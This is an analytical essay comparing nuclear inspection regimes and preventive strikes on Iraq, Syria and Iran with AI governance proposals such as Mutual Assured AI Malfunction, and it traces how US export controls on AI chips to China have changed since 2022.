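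## Nuclear precedents for inspection and for one-off strikes

Nobody has yet tried any of these plans for AI, but governments have been trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since 1946, mostly by inspection and a few times by bombing. Their record bears on the claims in the debate over pivotal acts that inspection keeps widening once it begins and that a single strike can be enough.

### Why inspection looked hopeless in 1946

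Early in 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of its thinking. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

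*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that a treaty against atomic bombs, with international inspectors to check compliance, "holds no promise" of adequate security, mainly because civilian and military work are nearly identical until the last steps. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and can make either fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium. If countries kept such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended, and a government could change its mind after they left.

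Effective inspection would also have been very intrusive. The consultants cited an estimate that one enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the employees as well as the instruments. They expected friction when so many foreigners with special privileges started asking questions in mines and factories. They also doubted that able scientists would want to make a career of looking for other people's violations, in which case the inspectors would soon know less than the people they inspected.

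The Acheson-Lilienthal report's alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine or operating small research reactors. In its letter introducing the report, Acheson's committee praised the plan for taking over only the activities that threatened international security and leaving other research as free as possible.

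The Authority's monopoly would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is illegal whatever its owner wants the uranium for, so inspectors need not judge anyone's motives. The plan put more property under international control to reduce the number of people inspectors had to watch. A similar rule for AI would let only an international body own large clusters of chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the chips with their owners, so its inspectors also have to find out what the chips are computing.

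The Authority's scope would still have grown. The report's chapter on the Authority's functions tasks it with surveying continuously for new deposits and looking for ways to extract uranium and thorium from materials that contain very little of them. Each improvement in extraction would have added ordinary rock to what the Authority had to control.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the Lilienthal group's plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed, so nobody found out how far its controls would have gone. Governments later adopted the inspections that Lilienthal's group had rejected, and these have worked better than the group expected. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people once feared, although alliances,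 cost and public opinion also helped keep the number down.

### How safeguards widened

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the inspections, which it calls safeguards. At first they covered only particular items. If one country sold another a reactor, inspectors might check that reactor and its fuel but nothing else in the buyer's territory.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended safeguards to all the nuclear material in a member state, except in the five recognised nuclear powers. The government declares its material, and inspectors use scales, seals, cameras and accounts to check that none is missing. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb disappears. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agreements also covered material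 that a government had failed to declare, but in practice inspectors went to the places governments had declared.

Inspections failed badly in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They were surprised by how large the hidden programme was and how close it had come to producing a bomb, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

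The IAEA's member states responded in stages. In 1992, the agency's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked governments to report a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of a few months before nuclear material arrived. In the mid-1990s, inspectors began wiping surfaces inside declared plants and analysing the dust, because a few particles can reveal how highly a plant has enriched uranium.

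The largest change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that states can add to their existing one. It requires a government to report its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including research that uses no nuclear material. The government must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit other locations on 24 hours' notice, or any building on a site they are already inspecting on as little as two hours' notice. They can take samples on both kinds of visit.

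Inspection widened from single items to all declared material, and then to equipment, buildings and research. Most of this growth followed from the original aim. Iraq had shown that a government could hide a weapons programme from inspectors who only counted declared uranium, however carefully they did so.

### Where the widening stopped

Forty years after the IAEA was founded, its inspectors still worked almost entirely on things connected with nuclear fuel. The Additional Protocol's definition of reportable research excludes basic science, as well as medical, agricultural and most industrial uses of radioactive isotopes. When inspectors enter a sensitive building, the government can cover equipment or restrict their route to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still settle the question they came to answer. The agency employs a few hundred inspectors worldwide,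 while Bostrom's surveillance tags would need hundreds of thousands of officers even if alarms were rare.

Safeguards also depend on consent. More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal but left in 2003.

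Controls on individuals did grow, but mostly through national law. In 2004, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to supplying centrifuge technology to other countries through a private network. The Security Council then required every state to outlaw such trade by private groups and individuals. This affected exporters, banks and customs officers even in countries with no nuclear industry. The requirement was to make certain transactions illegal, and governments did not have to monitor everyone with a knowledge of physics.

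In 1999, American newspapers reported a notable case of function creep, in which US intelligence had eavesdropped on Iraqi military communications through the UN commission searching Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes. The commission was separate from the IAEA, and Iraq had accepted it only after losing a war. Its inspectors' unusually wide access made them especially useful to spies. An AI inspectorate that could enter any laboratory and interview any researcher would interest intelligence agencies for the same reason.

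The need for consent protects people from an overreaching inspectorate, but it also lets a government stop inspections. In September 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared nuclear facilities, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anyone who thinks a single secret AI project would be fatal could hardly accept a system that lets governments shut inspectors out.

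### The help that physics gave

Nuclear inspectors could leave most people alone partly because understanding how a bomb works isn't enough to build one, and the ingredients are hard to make. Uranium is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Obtaining the 25 kg of it that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and a substantial enrichment plant. Plutonium requires a reactor, and then a plant to separate it from intensely radioactive fuel.

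The IAEA has also kept these thresholds nearly fixed since the 1970s. If they fell threefold every year, as Scher and colleagues assume for AI's computing needs, a 25 kg threshold would drop to about 100 grams after five years. Inspectors would then have to account for samples in ordinary university laboratories, and exempting basic science would be much harder to defend.

Enrichment became easier to hide. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge was one of the largest buildings in the world, while a centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain. The Additional Protocol's rules on centrifuge parts are a response to this, much as a treaty cap on AI training would have to tighten as algorithms improved. But the shift to centrifuges took decades, so governments had time to negotiate new rules.

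Uranium and plutonium also can't be copied. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, an inventory will show that 8 kg is missing, whereas a thief who copies a trained AI model leaves the original in place and nothing missing for an inventory to find. AI chips resemble nuclear material in this respect, so nuclear history suggests that a narrow inspectorate could work for as long as dangerous training needs a great many chips.

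### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that had not yet started operating. For many years people cited the raid as proof that one strike can stop a weapons programme.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* reassesses the raid thirty years later, using several new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the history of Iraq's programme. It finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced the Iraqis to take a slower and more difficult technical route because they no longer had the reactor. Despite gross inefficiency, a decade later they were on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

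This depends on what Iraq was doing before the raid. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which discusses the study, the Iraqi programme had little direction, political support for a weapons option was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts that after the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The new effort relied on enriched uranium, which Iraqi scientists could work on in ordinary-looking buildings, without an obvious reactor for an enemy to bomb.

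A defender of the raid can reply that nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He might have become more determined anyway, perhaps during the war with Iran that began in 1980, and then he would have had plutonium as well. New Iraqi documents can show when officials started a programme, but not what would have happened without the raid. The study makes a good case that the raid increased the long-term danger, but it can't prove it.

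The evidence from Iraq that one strike was not enough is stronger. An American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha again in 1991, and UN inspectors then spent years dismantling what was left. They achieved what the bombing had not, but could do so only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, partly because Iraq had never convinced it that they were gone.

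### Syria after al-Kibar

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria is the best example of a strike that did not need to be repeated. On 6 September, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. US officials said the following year that the building had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building on the site.

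The Syrian government let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain, and the government refused them further access. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another, and Israel had no need to attack its nuclear programme again.

Several things made this strike easier than most. Syria had put nearly all its effort into one building and depended on a foreign supplier, so it couldn't just order its own engineers to start again. Israel said nothing in public about the attack until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing had happened that called for retaliation. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area, so many people are glad there was no reactor there.

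Even after Israel's strike destroyed its target, the IAEA had to keep asking for eighteen years what else Syria had built. Inspectors had found more uranium particles at a related site, but they got full cooperation only from the new government that followed Assad's fall in December 2024.

An AI project rarely depends on one building. A developer may rent data centres in several countries and can store a copy of its model in another. The closest equivalent to al-Kibar would be the AI project of a small state that had bought all its chips from one supplier and employed few people able to use them.

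### Iran since June 2025

Iran had several large sites, its own engineers and a stock of uranium that it could move. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them (Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan) on 21 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

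Officials immediately disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's atomic energy commission estimated "many years", the Pentagon one to two years, and Grossi a "matter of months" before Iran could enrich uranium again. These estimates partly measure different things, since Iran could restart a few centrifuges sooner than it could rebuild a whole industry.

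US intelligence agencies estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. According to The Express Tribune (2026), their estimate was three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards, a gain of three to nine months. A summary of *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) gives nine months before and one year after, which would be a gain of only three months. Iran would use up this extra time only while working on a bomb, which it may not be doing, but the delay is short for attacks on this scale.

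The main reason is probably Iran's enriched uranium. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told the Miami Herald that as far as anyone knows, Iran still has all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. US officials have considered sending soldiers to retrieve it. Destroying the centrifuges therefore left the harder task of getting rid of the uranium.

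The strikes also cut off inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

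Access seemed to recover for a while. In November 2025, IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been bombed. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* explains that Iran had already declared void an inspection agreement reached in Cairo. A year later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

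### Why more force followed in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said one aim was to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* finds no sign in satellite images that Iran had resumed the most sensitive nuclear work. Grossi said at the time that his agency saw no structured programme to build weapons.

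The second war also extended well beyond nuclear sites. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists the destruction of Iran's ballistic missiles among Trump's objectives. American aircraft bombed military targets on Kharg Island, the country's main oil export hub, and the US Navy began a blockade in April, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Israel and the United States hit Natanz again in March, but nuclear targets were not the priority, and US intelligence didn't change its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

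The limits of the 2025 strikes explain at most part of this war, since the governments had other quarrels. But those strikes had left uranium that nobody could account for, and the attackers had no inspectors to reassure them, so each suspicious building could become a reason for another attack. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) described Trump threatening another suspected nuclear site, a year after he had called the damage to Iran's nuclear sites "obliteration".

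The Iranians also rebuild after strikes. Israel has twice bombed Taleghan 2, a site connected with explosives research, and ynet's *New satellite images* (2026) describes repairs there. The Iranians could be restoring the building out of defiance or preparing to use it, and it is hard to tell which without inspectors.

After a ceasefire in April and a memorandum signed in June, the United States and Iran gave themselves 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and on sanctions, but missed the deadline on 17 August. Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck Iran's air defences again in early November. According to Semblen's *Trump and Araghchi comment on US-Iran deal* (2026), Trump said on 1 December that he wasn't looking for an agreement and that the blockade would last "as long as we need". Eighteen months after a twelve-day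 campaign, the blockade therefore had no exit condition.

On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said that talks were still possible if Washington was serious, while a naval commander said that the Strait of Hormuz remained closed. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the commander put traffic through the strait at five or six ships a day, down from more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day). The closure has raised oil prices, mostly for people who have no part in enriching uranium.

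The strikes may also have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the case for a weapon may be growing among Iran's leaders. Bunn, in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, accepts that the attacks set Iran back but warns that they may have ruined the chances of an effective nuclear deal for years. If Iran does pursue a bomb, it will be following Iraq's path after 1981 from a much better starting position. It has not done so yet, and a government that has lost its enrichment plants may still decide that a bomb isn't worth another war.

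### What a larger set of attacks shows

Three cases are too few to say how often strikes work. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys more than a dozen attacks by states on nuclear facilities since 1941, many of them during wars that started for other reasons.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined a range of past attacks, rather than Osirak alone, to see whether bombing delays a weapons programme. They considered both the direct loss of equipment and indirect effects, such as changes in the target's determination or in foreign suppliers' willingness to help. They found that strikes are more useful than sceptics believe but less reliable than supporters claim. They found modest evidence of delay in some cases, but the conditions that helped in those cases may be hard to repeat.

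The oldest case shows that "a successful strike" can mean several strikes. During the Second World War, Germany relied on a plant at Vemork in Norway for the heavy water in its reactor experiments. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers attacked the plant in November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry, killing Norwegian civilians. The Allies kept the heavy water from Germany, but they needed agents in the area for a year to know what to attack next.

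This kind of comparison has limits. Governments choose which programmes to bomb, and may choose those that worry them most or look easiest to destroy. A programme that stalled after an attack might have stalled anyway. With so few cases, changing one or two judgements about what would have happened without an attack could change the overall finding.

Strikes have worked best when the target depended on a single thing it couldn't replace, such as Syria's foreign-built reactor, and less well when it had its own experts and a second route to the bomb. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A company that destroyed its rivals' AI chips would face the same difficulty, because the rivals would still have their researchers and would have a strong reason to hide their next cluster.

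### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an AI strategy based on repeated sabotage. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

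Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Either prospect gives other states a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, so the threat may deter everyone without anyone carrying it out. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt.

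The threatened response escalates from spying on a rival's projects to covert interference, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and possibly to physical attacks. At the extreme, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. The three authors want governments to explain these stages to one another in advance, so that none mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built away from cities, and suggest that states could agree on inspections to make the arrangement more stable.

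Unlike a pivotal act, MAIM does not require anyone to build an AGI first, and no single project wins. It also explicitly does not rely on a single decisive blow. The threat and the spying both have to last for as long as someone might make a bid for superintelligence. Since the danger lies in what a project is about to achieve, spies would want to know about its researchers and methods as well as its buildings.

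In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold criticises this form of deterrence on the grounds that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see than Cold War arsenals were. Each side in the Cold War could count missiles and would have noticed a launch. Chips and electricity use are imperfect guides to AI progress, because a developer with better algorithms may need less of both. A breakthrough might also leave only a short time to react. A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or sabotage a project that wasn't one. More intensive spying might reduce these mistakes, but the rival could mistake it for preparation for an attack.

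False alarms could be common. Suppose a state watches ten large foreign projects, none close to superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance per year of looking as if it were. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 40%. Leaders needn't attack after every alarm, but each one would give them a reason to demand closer access to the project.

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. A government may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance of losing a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars, and it would have trouble hiding a site that uses as much electricity as a city. This is a good reply while the leading projects need such sites. Like a treaty's limits, it gets weaker as better algorithms reduce that need.

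An attacker also learns little from sabotage about what remains. If the developer has a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, the attacker is in the same position as the United States and Israel, which have not known where Iran's most important uranium is since they destroyed its visible nuclear plants in June 2025.

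## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls to try to keep the best AI chips out of China. These controls are the closest anyone has come to denying advanced AI hardware to a rival, while states have so far only discussed sabotaging one another's AI projects. An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled chip to a restricted buyer. Over four years, BIS has extended the controls to memory, chipmaking machines and rented computers. The government has also dropped or loosened some of them, mostly for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

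### The first limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. Officials would normally refuse a licence. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

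BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of its citizens. It didn't mention AI escaping human control. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment. Americans now needed a licence to help China make advanced chips, even if they didn't know what the chips were for, so from the start the controls applied to some engineers as well as to goods.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

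The controls covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both computing performance and data transfer speed, so Nvidia could sell China chips that stayed below either one. It made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but calculated as fast as the originals. The H800 was legal even though its performance score of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold.

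A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test. It controlled any data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800, and any that scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density limit, a buyer could have replaced one chip that scored 4,800 with three small ones that each scored 1,600. To stay below that limit, a chip that scores 1,600 has to be larger than about 270 square millimetres, which makes it expensive for its speed. Sellers also had to notify the bureau before exporting a second tier of weaker chips to China.

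Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. This fell just short of both thresholds for the second tier, a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 was much worse than an H100 for training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Data exchange (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
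|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H100, H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The 2023 revision also dealt with Chinese companies that were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or using data centres abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), sellers anywhere now needed a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent was based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers therefore had to find out who owned their customers as well as where the chips were going. BIS also required licences for exports to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, though it expected to grant most of these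 licences.

Almost all of these changes responded to ways around the first rule, including legal redesigns. Officials also tried to keep the new limits from gradually spreading to ordinary electronics by exempting chips that scored below 4,800 and weren't designed or marketed for data centres. But Nvidia's best gaming card already scored above 4,800, and the company made a slower version for China. As gaming chips get faster, a fixed limit covers more consumer products.

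### Memory and machines

By 2024, Chinese companies were investing heavily in making their own chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded on 2 December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (WorldECR, 2024). It also added 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

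BIS also claimed authority over some machines made abroad with American technology or containing chips made with it. A factory in Malaysia that had never dealt with an American customer might now need US permission to ship a machine to China.

This widening followed from the original aim, because a ban on selling chips achieves little once the buyer can make them. It was not a response to evasion, since a Chinese company that builds its own equipment isn't breaking an American export rule.

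BIS also justified its memory controls with a newer concern, that AI using this memory could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The 2022 rule was about what the Chinese state might do, but non-experts in any country could pose this danger. In January 2025, BIS cited the same danger to justify controls on most of the world.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the outgoing Biden administration's plan to regulate the global spread of the most advanced AI models and large clusters of chips. It exempted 18 allies and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. A typical allocation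 was about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. Small orders and certain approved companies did not count towards it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also describes limits on where companies could put their chips. An American company with a general authorisation and a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and certain allied countries together. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one other country.

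The rule would also have imposed what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The controls would have covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless their weights were publicly available. Closed models weaker than the best public one would also have been exempt, regardless of how much computing was used to train them, so the controls would have loosened as public models improved.

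The AI diffusion rule was partly meant to stop chips reaching China through third countries. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it would also keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries. This aim differed from denying chips to China's armed forces, and it meant limiting exports to countries that nobody suspected of helping China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a shift from a simple line around China and a few other countries to a "sweeping, interventionist framework". Officials announced the new purpose openly, so it wasn't function creep.

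### A withdrawal two days before the deadline

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where American companies announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose chip imports the rule would have capped.

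The Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the largest expansion of the controls, before anyone had to comply with it. On the same day, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that extended the controls to Chinese chips. According to Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the guidance treated three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips as off limits to everyone, including people outside the United States. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably needed American technology to make them. Controls meant to keep American chips out of China now also discouraged other countries from buying Chinese chips, which incidentally helped Nvidia.

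The withdrawal also left people unsure which rules were in force. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as the 2023 revision had required. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a gap of about 18 months may have let such companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed.

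### Selling to China again

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits. By July, officials had promised to grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, whose score is nearly seven times the H20's, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips of this class and began to judge them case by case. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a company's shipments to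 China could not exceed half of what it sold to American customers. The buyer had to show that it had security procedures.

The testing requirement, meant to protect national security, also helped the government raise money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, so the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

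Nvidia and its supporters argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban would give their business to Huawei. The administration also wanted to protect a trade truce with China, which had shown that it could cut off supplies of rare-earth metals. Neither these reasons nor a payment to the US Treasury makes the H200 less useful for designing weapons.

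A better defence of selling China the H200 is that Nvidia's newest chips were by then several times faster, so China would still be behind. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead, because the export limit can rise as the leader's chips improve. But if a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in itself, it stays dangerous however fast the leader's chips become.

### Smuggling and chips that report their location

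Legal sales didn't end smuggling, because Chinese buyers still wanted chips that Nvidia couldn't sell them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers typically use shell companies and false paperwork to send chips through countries where a large order looks normal.

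The most prominent current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that the deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed were worth $12 billion.

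Cases like this have led to proposals for chips that report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into controlled chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in an optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest.

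Checking a chip's location would be much less intrusive than the draft treaty's monitoring, because it shows roughly where the chip is without revealing what it computes. It would also be easy to expand. A smuggled chip might never reply, and officials would then have to decide whether to send an inspector or shut it off remotely. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms. Nvidia has developed optional location software for its customers but opposes mandatory kill switches.

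Proposals to track chips have already affected sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. As of mid-November 2026, the Associated Press still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate. Other bills would let Congress review export licences for China and make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

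### Renting computers instead of buying them

Even a perfect location check wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. BIS asked for comments on cloud services in October 2023, and Representative Michael Lawler later introduced a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The House passed it, but it was not yet law when BIS acted on its own in November 2026.

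*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or owned by one. Data centres that serve such companies must also identify their end users. The rule restores the earlier licence requirements for many countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Johnson reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

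The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented computers to get around existing controls. That description is fair, and the expansion follows from the original aim. But the rule again changes who is affected by the controls. In 2022, an exporter had to know what it was selling and where it was going, whereas a data centre in Malaysia now has to know who owns the companies that rent its machines.

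The rule may also give American companies a commercial advantage. In the five added countries, it exempts sales to companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports them, while local competitors have to wait for a licence. American companies may well be less likely to divert chips. Wang (2026) adds in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

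Diplomacy also affects enforcement. After the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the department might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came out as Trump left for a trip during which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

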